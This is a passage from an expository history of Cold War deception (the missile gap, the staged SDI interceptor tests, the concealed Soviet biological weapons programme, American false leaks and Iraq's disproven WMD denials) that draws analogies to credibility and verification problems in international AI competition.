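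A launch like Sputnik proves a rocket works but reveals little about how many its owner can build. American analysts had almost no direct evidence of Soviet production, so they gave weight to what Soviet leaders said. The CIA's history records that in June 1959 two of its officials wrote a paper accepting as fact the Soviet claim that mass production had begun. As late as June 1961, a secret estimate by the CIA (1961) had a section on "Pertinent Soviet Statements".

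The forecasts differed widely. The table's 1960 figures come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). Its September 1961 figures come from a joint estimate by the US intelligence agencies, which appears, with a note on the Air Force's dissent, in the US State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*.

| Who made the estimate, and when | Soviet ICBMs ready to launch in 1961 | In mid-1963 |
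|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | About 50 | About 250 |

Photographs from Corona, the first American spy satellites, led analysts to lower their estimates of how many ICBMs the Soviet Union had. Analysts learned what a launch site looked like from pictures of the Soviet test range, then searched for similar sites elsewhere. They found only a few, and many suspected sites were empty. By September 1961 they believed they had good coverage of more than half the territory where the Soviet Union was most likely to put ICBMs. They also had documents from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West. Their new estimate was still too high, but after it the missile gap was no longer a serious intelligence claim.

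The same estimate explained why the Soviet force was so small. The first Soviet ICBM was reliable but too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers. Around 1958, Soviet leaders apparently decided to build only a few and wait for a better model. Meanwhile, they had deployed 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, mostly aimed at Europe. The analysts concluded that Soviet propaganda had "assiduously cultivated an image of great ICBM strength".

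The public did not see this estimate. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, President Eisenhower had earlier doubted the gap, partly because of photographs from secret U-2 spy flights, but refused to share that evidence with his opponents. So when John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960, the administration would not publish its best evidence against it. In October 1961 Kennedy's deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States could strike back after a surprise attack with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could use in a first strike.

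By then the American build-up was well under way. In March 1961 Kennedy had asked Congress to raise the planned number of submarines carrying Polaris nuclear missiles from 19 to 29, and to fund more production capacity for Minuteman, a new ICBM that could be stored ready to fire. The air force's bomber and missile command wanted 10,000 Minutemen, according to the military writer John Gresham. The United States eventually deployed 1,000.

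### How much of the build-up did the bluff cause?

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. His statement gives some support to the view that bad information caused the build-up. But Khrushchev was only partly responsible for the shortage of information, and three facts suggest that his lies were a contributing cause of the build-up rather than the main one.

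The Gaither committee called for hundreds more missiles before Khrushchev claimed to be mass-producing his own. It was reacting to real Soviet rocket tests and to the vulnerability of American bombers.

The armed services heard the same boasts but reached different conclusions. In 1960 the Air Force forecast four times as many Soviet ICBMs for the following year as the Army and Navy did. The Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, had the most to gain from a high figure. Even after the satellite photographs, its intelligence chief estimated at least twice as many Soviet ICBMs as the other agencies did.

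Finally, the build-up continued after the gap had disappeared, partly because of domestic politics. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* is fairly lenient about Kennedy's figures, since the intelligence agencies had supplied estimates that they later revised. It criticises him more for implying that a new president could change the basic strategic situation.

A boast can matter less than it seems if the rival plans for the worst case. Suppose analysts think there is a 10% chance that a country has 200 missiles and a 90% chance that it has 10. The expected number is 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 10 = 29. If a boast raises the chance of the larger force to 20%, the expected number rises to 48. A planner who prepares for the expected number will order more missiles, but one who prepares for the worst case was already planning for 200. The boast will influence the second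 planner only if it raises the worst case above 200 or helps persuade a legislature to pay for more missiles.

Khrushchev's claims probably had most influence in 1959 and 1960, when Americans had little other evidence about Soviet missile production. The claims later harmed his own country. Once the United States had exposed the Soviet shortage and begun deploying missiles by the hundred, the Soviet Union had far fewer weapons that could reach the United States than the United States had aimed at it. Many historians think Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to make up the difference. Later in the decade the Soviet Union expanded its own ICBM force. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, American analysts then underestimated the Soviet buildup and failed to see how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American deployments.

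A rival that believes a boast meant to discourage it may therefore speed up instead. Khrushchev needed the United States to feel too threatened to resist him but not so threatened that it built more missiles, and he could not control which response he got.

### Could there be a missile gap in AI?

In 2022 Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risks, compared competition over AI with the missile gap and the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. Many of the project's scientists joined because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first, but Germany decided in 1942 not to make a comparable effort. Belfield argued that in both cases able and well-meaning people sped up a dangerous technology because they wrongly believed they were in a desperate race. He thought the missile gap might have brought forward the development and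 stockpiling of ICBMs by about five years.

Belfield feared that experts would make the same mistake about a Chinese project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do most of what people can do. An American crash programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project's peak year would have cost about $84 billion a year, or 0.4% of national output. Belfield concluded that governments should make sure a rival is racing before they start to race, that they should be wary of demands for secrecy, and that scientists should use their power to refuse to take part. His warning about secrecy fits the missile gap well, since Eisenhower kept his best evidence from the public.

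The comparison is weaker in other respects. ICBMs had no commercial market, but companies in both countries already build and sell advanced AI, so the competition would continue even if a government found out that its rival had no crash programme. In a modern "gap", a government is more likely to misjudge how close its rival is, or what it intends, than whether it has a programme at all.

Calling the missile race an illusion is also misleading. The Soviet Union had postponed its main deployment, partly because its first missile was impractical. The September 1961 estimate still expected Soviet leaders to want several hundred ICBMs, and they later built a large force. Ellsberg inferred from the small number of missiles in 1961 that the Soviet Union had never been pursuing world conquest as Hitler had. That may be right, but a technical delay would have produced the same number.

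Satellites could settle the question in 1961 because missiles needed large launch sites, but they cannot show what an unreleased AI model can do. Estimates can also be too low. Belfield noted that American officials had expected the Soviet Union to take about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it had one four years after the war. A government that assumed every report of a rival's progress was exaggerated, as the missile gap was, could underestimate its rival in the same way. In formal models of AI races, the effect of accurate estimates on safety depends on how far apart the competitors are.

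### The interceptor that was supposed to look successful

In March 1983 President Reagan announced a research programme to defend the United States against nuclear missiles. It was officially called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), and critics called it "Star Wars". The Army was already testing an interceptor meant to destroy a warhead by colliding with it in space. This project, the Homing Overlay Experiment, had been planned since 1976. In each of four tests in 1983 and 1984, the Army launched a target from California and an interceptor from Kwajalein, an atoll in the Pacific. The interceptor had to find the target with a heat sensor and steer into it.

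The first three tests failed. In the fourth, on 10 June 1984, the interceptor hit the target about 100 miles above the ocean. Officials compared the hit to "hitting a bullet with a bullet".

In August 1993 The New York Times reported allegations that the fourth test had been rigged. According to the Los Angeles Times' summary of the story, *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says*, four unnamed former officials described a programme to feed the Soviet Union "half-truths and lies" about SDI. They alleged that officials had rigged the test, that false information had also reached Congress, and that the deception had helped persuade the Soviet Union to spend tens of billions of dollars on a response. David Usborne's *Reagan's great lie in the sky* (1993) described the alleged method, a radio beacon on the target that guided the interceptor to it. One of the four officials said that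 another failure would have cost the programme hundreds of millions of dollars in congressional funding.

Officials who had worked on the test denied this. William Inglis, its civilian director, said there was a beacon but it was for range safety. But he told Time magazine that the Army had heated the target to 100°F (38°C) before launch, which made it easier for a heat sensor to find, and that the target carried explosives.

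The General Accounting Office (GAO), which carried out investigations for Congress, reported in July 1994. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) confirmed part of the story and rejected its central charge:

| Question | What GAO found |
|---|---|
| Was there a plan to deceive? | Yes. The aim was to make near misses look like hits and so influence Soviet views of American missile defence. |
| When did it apply? | To the first two tests. Officials dropped it before the third. |
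| Did it affect any result? | No. |
| Did the interceptor hit the target in the fourth test? | Yes. The collision destroyed the target, not an explosive charge. |
| Did a beacon guide it there? | No. Its own heat sensor did. |
| Did the Army make the target easier to see? | Yes, and GAO thought this reasonable because the sensor's performance was uncertain. |
| Did the Pentagon tell Congress? | It disclosed neither the plan nor the change to the target. |

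The Army planned to make the target explode as the interceptor flew past, so that a miss would look like a hit. According to Stars and Stripes' *Star wars tests allegedly rigged to deceive soviets* (1994), the deception never worked because the interceptors missed by too much for an explosion to fool anyone.

GAO's evidence on the collision is stronger than the unnamed officials' accounts, because its investigators analysed the test data and the project's records. GAO's conclusion that the Army did not misrepresent the interceptor's performance is more debatable. According to GAO, the experiment was meant to show whether an interceptor could hit a target representative of Soviet warheads. The announcement that the interceptor had succeeded was true, but a legislator who heard only that might reasonably have assumed that the Army had not made the target easier to find. Senator David Pryor,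 who had asked for the investigation, still thought that the changes to the fourth test were part of a pattern of deception.

### Did the Soviet Union change course?

Supporters of SDI have claimed that it helped to bankrupt the Soviet Union or force it to negotiate. One piece of evidence is a remark by the Russian politician Vladimir Lukin to Robert McFarlane, Reagan's former national security adviser. Usborne reports Lukin as saying that American policy had "accelerated our catastrophe by about five years", while Time reports him as saying that fear of competing in missile defence had sped up "the Gorbachev revolution". Both versions came through McFarlane, who had helped to shape the policy, and neither is specifically about the interceptor tests.

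Soviet documents suggest otherwise. Pavel Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War* (2017) draws on the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's Central Committee on the defence industry. The Soviet commission that supervised military industry met about 20 times in the third quarter of 1983, just after the two tests covered by the deception plan, but none of its agendas concerned missile defence. The main worry then was the arrival of American medium-range missiles in Europe.

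Soviet interest rose in 1985, but so did suspicion. The journalist David Hoffman writes in *Mutually Assured Misperception on SDI* that early that year the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, told its officers to find out whether an interceptor could really destroy a missile by hitting it, and whether SDI was a "large-scale disinformation operation". Kataev recalled that his office received about ten intelligence cables a day, 30 to 40% of them about SDI and missile defence. He thought the writers exaggerated because they were afraid of underestimating the threat. American analysts had made similar worst-case judgements during the missile gap.

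In July 1985 the Soviet government approved two large research programmes on missile defence and space weapons. Hoffman puts their estimated cost at tens of billions of roubles, but that figure is for proposed work rather than actual spending, so it does not by itself support the claim in The New York Times. Podvig found that most of the projects already existed, that few of the others got beyond paper studies and that the government made no commitment to deploy any of them. Arms designers had put old projects under a new heading to protect their funding. He found no evidence that SDI, or the Soviet response to it, added substantially to the burden of military spending.

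Soviet leaders also had a cheaper option than building their own shield. A committee under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototypes of laser and beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. By 1987 Soviet engineers had plans to defeat an American shield with decoys, faster-burning rockets and anti-satellite weapons. The CIA (1987) judged that a limited response of this general kind would have only a modest effect on the Soviet economy, but that a full response would require unprecedented spending. The Soviet Union never carried out most of its plans.

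The evidence on arms talks is harder to interpret. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Soviet negotiators offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons but withdrew the offer when Reagan refused to limit SDI. In 1987 they dropped their objections to SDI and signed a treaty abolishing medium-range missiles. Podvig argues that SDI obstructed an agreement Soviet leaders already wanted, and that they dropped their objections once they were confident of their countermeasures. His account fits the sequence better than the view that SDI produced the first offer. If fear of SDI had led the Soviet side to make concessions, it should have become less willing to make them once that fear faded.

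This evidence cannot isolate the effect of the deception plan, which never produced a fake success for Soviet analysts to believe. They were reacting to Reagan's speeches, the American budget and a Genuine collision in 1984. Podvig shows that the wider programme strengthened those in the Soviet arms industry who wanted to continue the race. They did not get all they asked for, since Velikhov and others could tell Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, that much of the American technology would not work for years. An overstated claim is more likely to make a rival speed up if the rival cannot check it independently or counter it cheaply.

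### Deceiving one's own side

The planners of the false explosions meant to deceive Moscow, but Congress would have received the same report of a hit. An American officer told The New York Times that the deception "wasn't designed to deceive Congress" and that others had used it improperly. The domestic effect did not depend on anyone's intention, because a faked test can fool a foreign intelligence service only if the government announces it as real, and legislators, journalists and allies hear the announcement too.

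Officials could have told a few members of Congress the truth in private, but GAO found that they never did. They had two reasons to stay silent. Each person they told might have leaked the plan, and a false success would have helped win the next year's budget. The first reason concerns national security, but officials can easily use it to hide the second.

The habit of reporting tests too favourably did not depend on a plan to fool Moscow. In a separate investigation, GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative* examined seven missile defence tests conducted between January 1990 and March 1992 and found that the SDI office had inaccurately described some results from four of them. The Soviet Union dissolved during this period, but the office still needed money from Congress.

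A government can also mislead voters by concealing what it knows about a rival. To keep the U-2 secret, Eisenhower let Americans argue about a missile gap that he doubted. He did not lie to them about Soviet missiles, but his silence had a similar effect to Khrushchev's boasts.

A government that exaggerated an AI system's abilities to deter a rival would face the same difficulty. Legislators might fund the system because of a staged demonstration, and military commanders might rely on it in a crisis.

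## Hidden biological weapons and false leaks in the Cold War

Khrushchev boasted of missiles he did not have, whereas his successors kept biological weapons in breach of a treaty they had signed and denied having them. Shortly before that treaty, American agencies used double agents to tell Moscow that the United States was still secretly developing such weapons, although President Richard Nixon had ended the work. Historians disagree about whether this lie encouraged the Soviet violation.

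### A ban without inspections

On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. The biologist Matthew Meselson explained the reasoning in a 2001 essay for The New York Review of Books. American research had shown that germs could kill people over large areas, but it was also showing other countries how to make the weapons. The United States was helping to create a new threat to itself while gaining nothing in return. It destroyed its stocks and let reporters watch.

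Britain proposed a treaty to ban biological weapons everywhere. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the British draft also banned research and provided for on-site checks, but the final text, which American and Soviet diplomats negotiated, did neither. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, which came into force in March 1975. The convention had no inspectors and did not oblige members to declare what their laboratories were doing. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

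The Biological Weapons Convention lets its members keep germs and toxins only in types and amounts justified by a peaceful purpose, such as preventing disease. So a laboratory is allowed to grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb, and outsiders may be unable to tell which it is doing from the bacteria alone.

The Soviet Union had been working on biological weapons since 1928. According to Leitenberg, it decided to expand the programme massively at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Kant thought this kind of secret reservation made a peace treaty worthless.

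The biologist Raymond Zilinskas, who co-wrote a 2012 history of the programme with Leitenberg, has tried to reconstruct the reasons. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia* (2016), he gives a central role to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Soviet leadership. Ovchinnikov wanted money for genetics, a science that Soviet leaders had suppressed until 1964. He supposedly said that the Communist Party's Central Committee would pay nothing for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The generals worried that the United States would use genetic engineering to make new weapons.

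This account rests mainly on interviews with civilian scientists who did not have access to top-level decisions. The documents from the time are still secret, and none of the military officers who ran the programme has explained it.

### How Biopreparat hid the programme

The expanded programme relied on Biopreparat, an organisation that was officially civilian but answered to the Soviet military. The cover was plausible because the country already had a large industry that used microbes to make medicines and food supplements, and its laboratories needed many of the same skills as military ones.

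Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 Soviet research, development and production sites, spread across Biopreparat and three ministries. At least seven or eight were standby factories that together could have begun making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of receiving the order. One, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, had ten 20,000-litre fermenters and machines for filling bombs. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) puts the programme's workforce at tens of thousands.

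Zilinskas points out that keeping the biological weapons secret offered the chance of a surprise attack but meant they had no deterrent value. Once the Soviet Union had signed the convention, it could no longer choose to reveal them.

Western governments learned little about the Soviet biological weapons programme for years. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Federation of American Scientists summary of the 2012 book, quotes the book's judgement that American intelligence in the 1970s was "meager and often of dubious value". Some Western experts also doubted that viruses could be genetically altered to make reliable weapons. Alibek, who had been the second most senior official in Biopreparat, recalls in *Biohazard* that excellent scientists told him nobody could do it.

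The programme also stayed secret for much longer than one would expect from simple arithmetic. If 1,000 people had understood what it was for, and each had a 0.1% chance of revealing it each year, the chance of a leak would have been about 63% a year. But the first defector came forward only in 1989, about 17 years after the expansion began. Soviet citizens could not easily leave the country, and the authorities told most employees only what their own work required.

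### The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak near a military biological facility in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, killed at least 64 people. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten or handled tainted meat. The lie was plausible because anthrax is mainly a disease of grazing animals, and people do catch it from infected carcasses.

American intelligence agencies suspected that the facility had released anthrax spores, but foreigners could not visit the city to check. In 1988 Soviet doctors came to the United States and presented the official explanation in detail. Meselson, who had invited them, found it plausible.

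He changed his mind after the Soviet Union collapsed and he could investigate for himself. In 1992 and 1993 he and his colleagues went to the city, interviewed survivors and victims' families, and mapped where each victim had been in the days before the outbreak. They published the results in the journal *Science* in 1994. Most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military facility, and livestock had died of anthrax in villages farther along the same line. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April, just before people began to fall ill, and bad meat would not explain why the cases lined up with the wind. Russian pathologists had also kept tissue from the victims, which showed that they had inhaled the spores.

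Western governments became suspicious within a year of the accident, but disproving the official story took 15 years. Soviet officials could control what doctors said and who entered the city, but they could not change the weather records or where people had died.

### Why the lie outlived its exposure

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) includes Soviet documents that show how officials responded. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested telling the West that the Sverdlovsk outbreak was under investigation, and exchanging some information. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict every earlier Soviet statement that the country had never had biological weapons, and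 the Foreign Ministry backed down the next day.

On 14 May 1990 the American and British ambassadors formally protested. The next day Lev Zaikov, who oversaw military industry, sent Mikhail Gorbachev a misleading account of the programme. In August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart, "We have no biological weapons." Shevardnadze had taken part in discussions of the cover-up, so this was a lie in the strict sense. He later hinted at the episode in his memoirs, adding, "Lying is always unproductive."

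Gorbachev's honesty is harder to judge. Leitenberg says the documents prove that Gorbachev knew about the illegal programme while denying it to Western leaders. Hoffman is more cautious about what Gorbachev knew before Zaikov's letter. Both think Soviet officials deceived Gorbachev, so some of his statements may have been honest mistakes about details.

British and American experts visited some of the sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious than before. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme and promised to close it. Alibek defected to the United States the same year. In September Russia signed a joint statement with Britain and the United States that promised access to Russia's military biological laboratories.

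The three governments agreed in principle to visit each other's military sites, but talks on how to do this had failed by 1996. Leitenberg blames the Russian negotiators, and notes that Yeltsin left in place the officials who had run the programme and advised him to continue it. Three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014. By then the Russian government had withdrawn Yeltsin's admission and claimed that the Soviet work had been purely defensive.

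An admission could not restore trust while the people who had lied still controlled the laboratories. Western governments could not tell whether Yeltsin's order had ended the programme or merely moved it out of sight.

The convention helped Moscow hide the programme by letting it appear to comply. The United States had already decided to give up its biological weapons, so the convention did not disarm it. The convention also gave Britain and the United States legal grounds for their protest in 1990. An unverified ban does most harm when a country that complies relies on it and neglects its defences. Zilinskas thinks the members of NATO, the Western military alliance, were poorly prepared for a biological attack.

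### False leaks about American weapons

The American deception began as an attempt to waste Soviet effort. In 1959 the FBI asked an army sergeant, Joseph Cassidy, to play volleyball at a gym near the White House where a Soviet intelligence officer also played. The officer recruited him, and Cassidy pretended to spy for the Soviet Union for 21 years. In C-SPAN's *Cassidy's Run* (2000), the journalist David Wise said Cassidy handed over about 45,000 pages of secret documents. The American military chiefs approved them all, and many were genuine so that Cassidy would seem valuable.

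For much of the 1960s Cassidy worked at Edgewood Arsenal in Maryland, where the Army developed nerve gas. He gave his Soviet contacts the formula for a nerve gas called GJ, which was deadly but which American chemists had found too unstable to store in a weapon. According to Wise, the aim was to make Soviet scientists spend time and money trying to produce something useless. The formula was real, so to that extent the leak was a misleading truth.

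The claims about biological weapons were plainly false. Leitenberg writes that the FBI and the Army began feeding the Soviet Union misleading information about chemical and biological research in 1965. After Nixon's announcement in November 1969, they used a double agent to report that the United States was continuing a covert offensive programme. Nixon's National Security Council and the CIA did not learn of these messages until early 1971. The operation had stopped by the middle of that year.

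### Did the false leaks influence Moscow?

Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former CIA analyst, thought the deception had backfired. His *Polyakov's Run* (2000) names Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer, as one of the double agents who passed on the story of a secret American programme. The journalist Erin Blakemore describes Polyakov as the most trusted American source on the Soviet military for nearly 25 years. Garthoff argued that the double agents' reports helped convince Soviet leaders that Washington was cheating, and noted that the Soviet Union stepped up its own work in January 1973. According to a newsletter account reprinted in Ramsay's *Cold War Stories*, Garthoff said in a talk that the related Cassidy operation might have spurred the Soviet Union to make deadlier chemical and biological agents.

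The argument depends heavily on the order of events:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1965 | The FBI and the Army begin their disinformation |
| November 1969 | Nixon renounces biological weapons |
| After November 1969 | A double agent reports that the American programme continues |
| Mid-1971 | The disinformation stops |
| End of 1971 | Soviet leaders approve a massive expansion |
| April 1972 | Both countries sign the convention |
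| January 1973 | Soviet leaders step up the work, according to Garthoff |

The false reports came early enough to influence the decision at the end of 1971. But they stopped before either country had signed the convention, so at most they could have led Soviet leaders to expect a future American breach of it.

Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the operation "a horrendous mistake" in their 2012 history. They thought it might have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the American programme had never ended. According to the Bangor Daily News, they also thought it might have led the Soviet Union to greatly expand its work on anthrax. In 2014 Leitenberg said, based on interviews with former officials and senior scientists, that the operation had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the convention. The two conclusions are compatible, since Soviet leaders could have decided to cheat for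 other reasons and then expanded their anthrax work because of the operation.

There is good evidence that many people in the Soviet programme thought the United States was cheating. Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed former scientists from the secret laboratories, all of whom had attended briefings where the KGB said so. Alibek believed that Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons was a hoax. In 1972 the Soviet health minister toured a former American weapons site that was becoming a cancer research centre, and complained that the visit was superficial.

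However, none of this shows that the double agents caused the belief. Soviet military intelligence often exaggerated American capabilities, which helped the armed forces get funding. Soviet officials also read American publications with suspicion. In 1970 a US Army journal published an article about weapons that would harm only certain ethnic groups. In the Soviet Union, such an article would almost always have meant that the government approved of the idea, and Zilinskas suspects Soviet officers assumed the same of the American one.

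The surviving documents do not show whether the false leaks led to the expansion of the Soviet programme. Leitenberg found no mention of the disinformation in Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992, but those papers begin 15 years after the decision. The leaks most likely strengthened an existing suspicion. Ovchinnikov's ambitions, the generals' fear of American technology and the low risk of detection could explain the expansion without the leaks.

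Even so, a false leak can do more damage than a false public statement, because people tend to believe a secret they think they have stolen. Suppose a Soviet analyst thought there was a 50% chance that Nixon's renunciation was genuine. Seeing the Army destroy its stocks would raise that estimate only to 0.50 ÷ (0.50 + 0.35), or about 59%, if the analyst thought there was a 70% chance that a cheating United States would stage the same destruction. Suppose a trusted agent then reported a secret programme. If the analyst thought the agent had an 80% chance of sending this report if the programme existed and a 5% chance if it did not, the estimate would fall to about 8%.

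The FBI's years of work to make its agents credible therefore made the lie more harmful. Washington could stop sending false reports, but it could not tell Moscow that the earlier ones were untrue without exposing the agents.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI research is at least as easy to disguise as biology. The same chips and engineers can produce a system for designing medicines or one for attacking computer networks, and a military project could share a data centre with a commercial one. Outsiders can observe some of the electricity and chips used in AI training, but this may not reveal what a system is for, just as satellite photographs of Soviet laboratories did not show what the scientists inside intended.

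A government that really did give up a weapon would also find it difficult to prove. Leitenberg and Zilinskas assume that Russian military laboratories still have samples of the strains that Soviet scientists engineered. An AI model is even easier to copy and store, so a government that deleted one could not easily show that no copy remained. A rival could doubt the deletion, as Moscow doubted Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons.

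Accidents inside a laboratory are less likely to expose a lie about AI, because the developer may hold the only records of a model misbehaving during testing. An accident that damages hospitals or power grids in other countries would leave evidence that the developer's government does not control, as the anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk did. Even then, investigators might struggle to tell a faulty AI system from a human attacker or an ordinary software error.

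Secrets about AI may leak sooner than Biopreparat's did, because many AI researchers work for private companies, change employers and have friends at competing firms. Soviet weapons scientists lived under police surveillance and could rarely travel. This difference would shrink if governments moved the most advanced AI work into closed military projects.

The law is different too. The convention banned biological weapons outright, so the Soviet Union had to deny that its programme existed. No comparable treaty bans advanced AI, and governments boast about their progress. They have more reason to lie about particular abilities, or about whether they are keeping to an agreed pause, than about having a programme.

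False leaks could do similar harm in either field. An intelligence agency might let a rival steal a training method that does not work, to waste the rival's computing power. It might also plant reports of a secret project to make the rival spread its efforts too thinly. If the agency's government later agreed to pause, the rival would already have what looked like stolen proof that the pause was a sham. The FBI and the Army kept up their deception for more than a year after Nixon's renunciation without the National Security Council's knowledge. A government that may one day want its rival to believe in a pause should let its negotiators veto such operations before they begin.

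## Iraq: why a true denial was not believed

Like the Soviet Union, Iraq at first lied by denying that it had weapons. By 2002 it no longer had them, and the denials of its leader, Saddam Hussein, were true. The American and British governments did not believe him, and they invaded in March 2003.

Much of the evidence about the Iraqi side comes from the Iraq Survey Group, a team of American, British and Australian investigators who searched the country after the invasion. Charles Duelfer, who directed its later work, presented its findings in the *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004). He concluded that Iraq had destroyed nearly all its chemical and biological weapons in 1991 and found no evidence that it still had stocks in 2003. American forces later recovered thousands of chemical munitions, but these were left over from the 1980s.

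Iraq's denial was true about its weapons but misleading about its intentions. Duelfer found no written plan to rebuild the arsenal, but almost no senior Iraqi thought Saddam had given up such weapons for good. Several officials expected him to start again once the United Nations lifted its sanctions.

### Weapons destroyed without records

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons programme and all missiles with a range over 150 km. Inspectors were to supervise the destruction, and Iraq could not freely export oil until it complied. Iraq declared parts of its chemical and missile programmes and tried to hide the nuclear and biological ones. According to *Regime Strategic Intent*, the chapter on Saddam's aims in Duelfer's report, Saddam expected the sanctions to last no more than three years.

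The inspectors proved more thorough than Saddam Hussein had expected. In July 1991 he told his son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who ran the weapons programmes, to destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons. Iraq did this in secret and kept no record of it, to hide how much it had made.

Because Iraq had destroyed weapons in secret, it could not prove that it had disarmed. Suppose inspectors knew that a factory had made 100 warheads but could account for only 80. The other 20 might be scrap or might be in a bunker, and Iraq had no records to show which. Amir al-Saadi, an adviser to Saddam, later said that the secret destruction had done Iraq as much harm as the decision to invade Kuwait.

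South Africa also dismantled its nuclear weapons in secret and admitted it only in 1993. But it let international inspectors examine its sites and its records of uranium production, and the inspectors found no reason to doubt its account.

### The defector and the chicken farm

By the summer of 1995 Iraq seemed close to persuading the inspectors. On 1 July it admitted that it had produced biological agents in bulk, though it still denied putting them into weapons. On 17 July Saddam threatened to end cooperation unless the Security Council lifted the sanctions.

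In August Kamel fled to Jordan after a family feud. Iraqi officials did not know what he would tell the inspectors, so they withdrew their latest declaration and admitted to a larger biological programme. They also had truckloads of hidden weapons documents to explain. Guards had burned about a quarter of them over nearly two days when someone thought of blaming Kamel. They drove the rest to his chicken farm by night, and officials then invited the chief UN inspector, Rolf Ekeus, to see the documents, which they claimed to have found there. The inspectors noticed pebbles in the dust on top of the boxes, as if someone had thrown dirt over them to make them look old.

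The documents were genuine, and Iraqi leaders regarded handing them over as a sign of goodwill. But they also proved that Iraq had been deceiving the inspectors for four years. The inspectors concluded that the deception came from the top of the government, and began searching places linked to Saddam's closest associates.

Kamel told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons. This was essentially true, but it had much less influence than the proof of concealment. In August 2002 the American vice president, Dick Cheney, cited Kamel's testimony as evidence that Iraq had resumed its efforts to acquire nuclear weapons. Kamel could not correct Cheney because relatives had killed him in February 1996, after he returned to Iraq.

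### How much a denial is worth

Let *p* be the chance, before Iraq makes any statement, that it has no banned weapons. Let *l* be the chance that it would deny having them if it had them. If Iraq would always deny having them when it had none, the chance that a denial is true is *p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*)*l*).

| Chance that Iraq is unarmed, before the denial | After the denial, if *l* = 0.1 | If *l* = 0.5 | If *l* = 0.9 |
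|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 71% | 33% | 22% |
| 50% | 91% | 67% | 53% |
| 80% | 98% | 89% | 82% |

Suppose a rival thinks there is an even chance that a state has no weapons. The state's denial makes this nearly certain if it would almost never lie about its weapons, but raises the estimate by only three percentage points if it would lie nine times out of ten. This is the problem of cheap talk again, and the state's record is one of the things that determine *l*.

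In this calculation, a denial from a known liar barely raises the hearer's belief, but it never lowers it. The discoveries of 1995 also lowered *p*, because a government that has taken such risks to hide a programme probably values it highly and so is more likely to have kept some of it. If *p* falls from 50% to 20% while *l* rises from 0.1 to 0.9, belief after a denial falls from 91% to 22%.

### Why confessing looked dangerous

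*Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, explains why Iraq's leaders hesitated to tell the whole truth. Continued denial would keep the sanctions in place, but further revelations also made the Security Council unlikely to lift them. The stakes were higher in 2002 and 2003, when, Braut-Hegghammer argues in a later summary of her research, any new admission of past deception would have strengthened the case for war.

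Under the formula, a confession can backfire. Suppose inspectors put both *p* and *l* at 50%, so that after a denial they think there is a 67% chance that Iraq is unarmed. Iraq then admits that several of its earlier declarations were false, and the inspectors raise *l* to 90%. Unless the confession also changes *p*, their confidence that Iraq is unarmed drops to 53%. To restore it to 67%, the evidence that comes with the confession would have to raise *p* to about 64%. A confession therefore helps only if it includes substantial proof, and Iraq had failed to keep much of the proof it needed.

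Iraq's experience seemed to confirm the danger of cooperating. It had handed over many documents in 1995, and more intrusive inspections followed. In 1998 inspectors found evidence that Iraq had loaded the nerve agent VX into missile warheads, which it had denied doing. Duelfer writes that by then Baghdad saw cooperation as "a trap, not a path to ending sanctions". Iraq ended full cooperation that August. The inspectors left in December, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return for almost four years.

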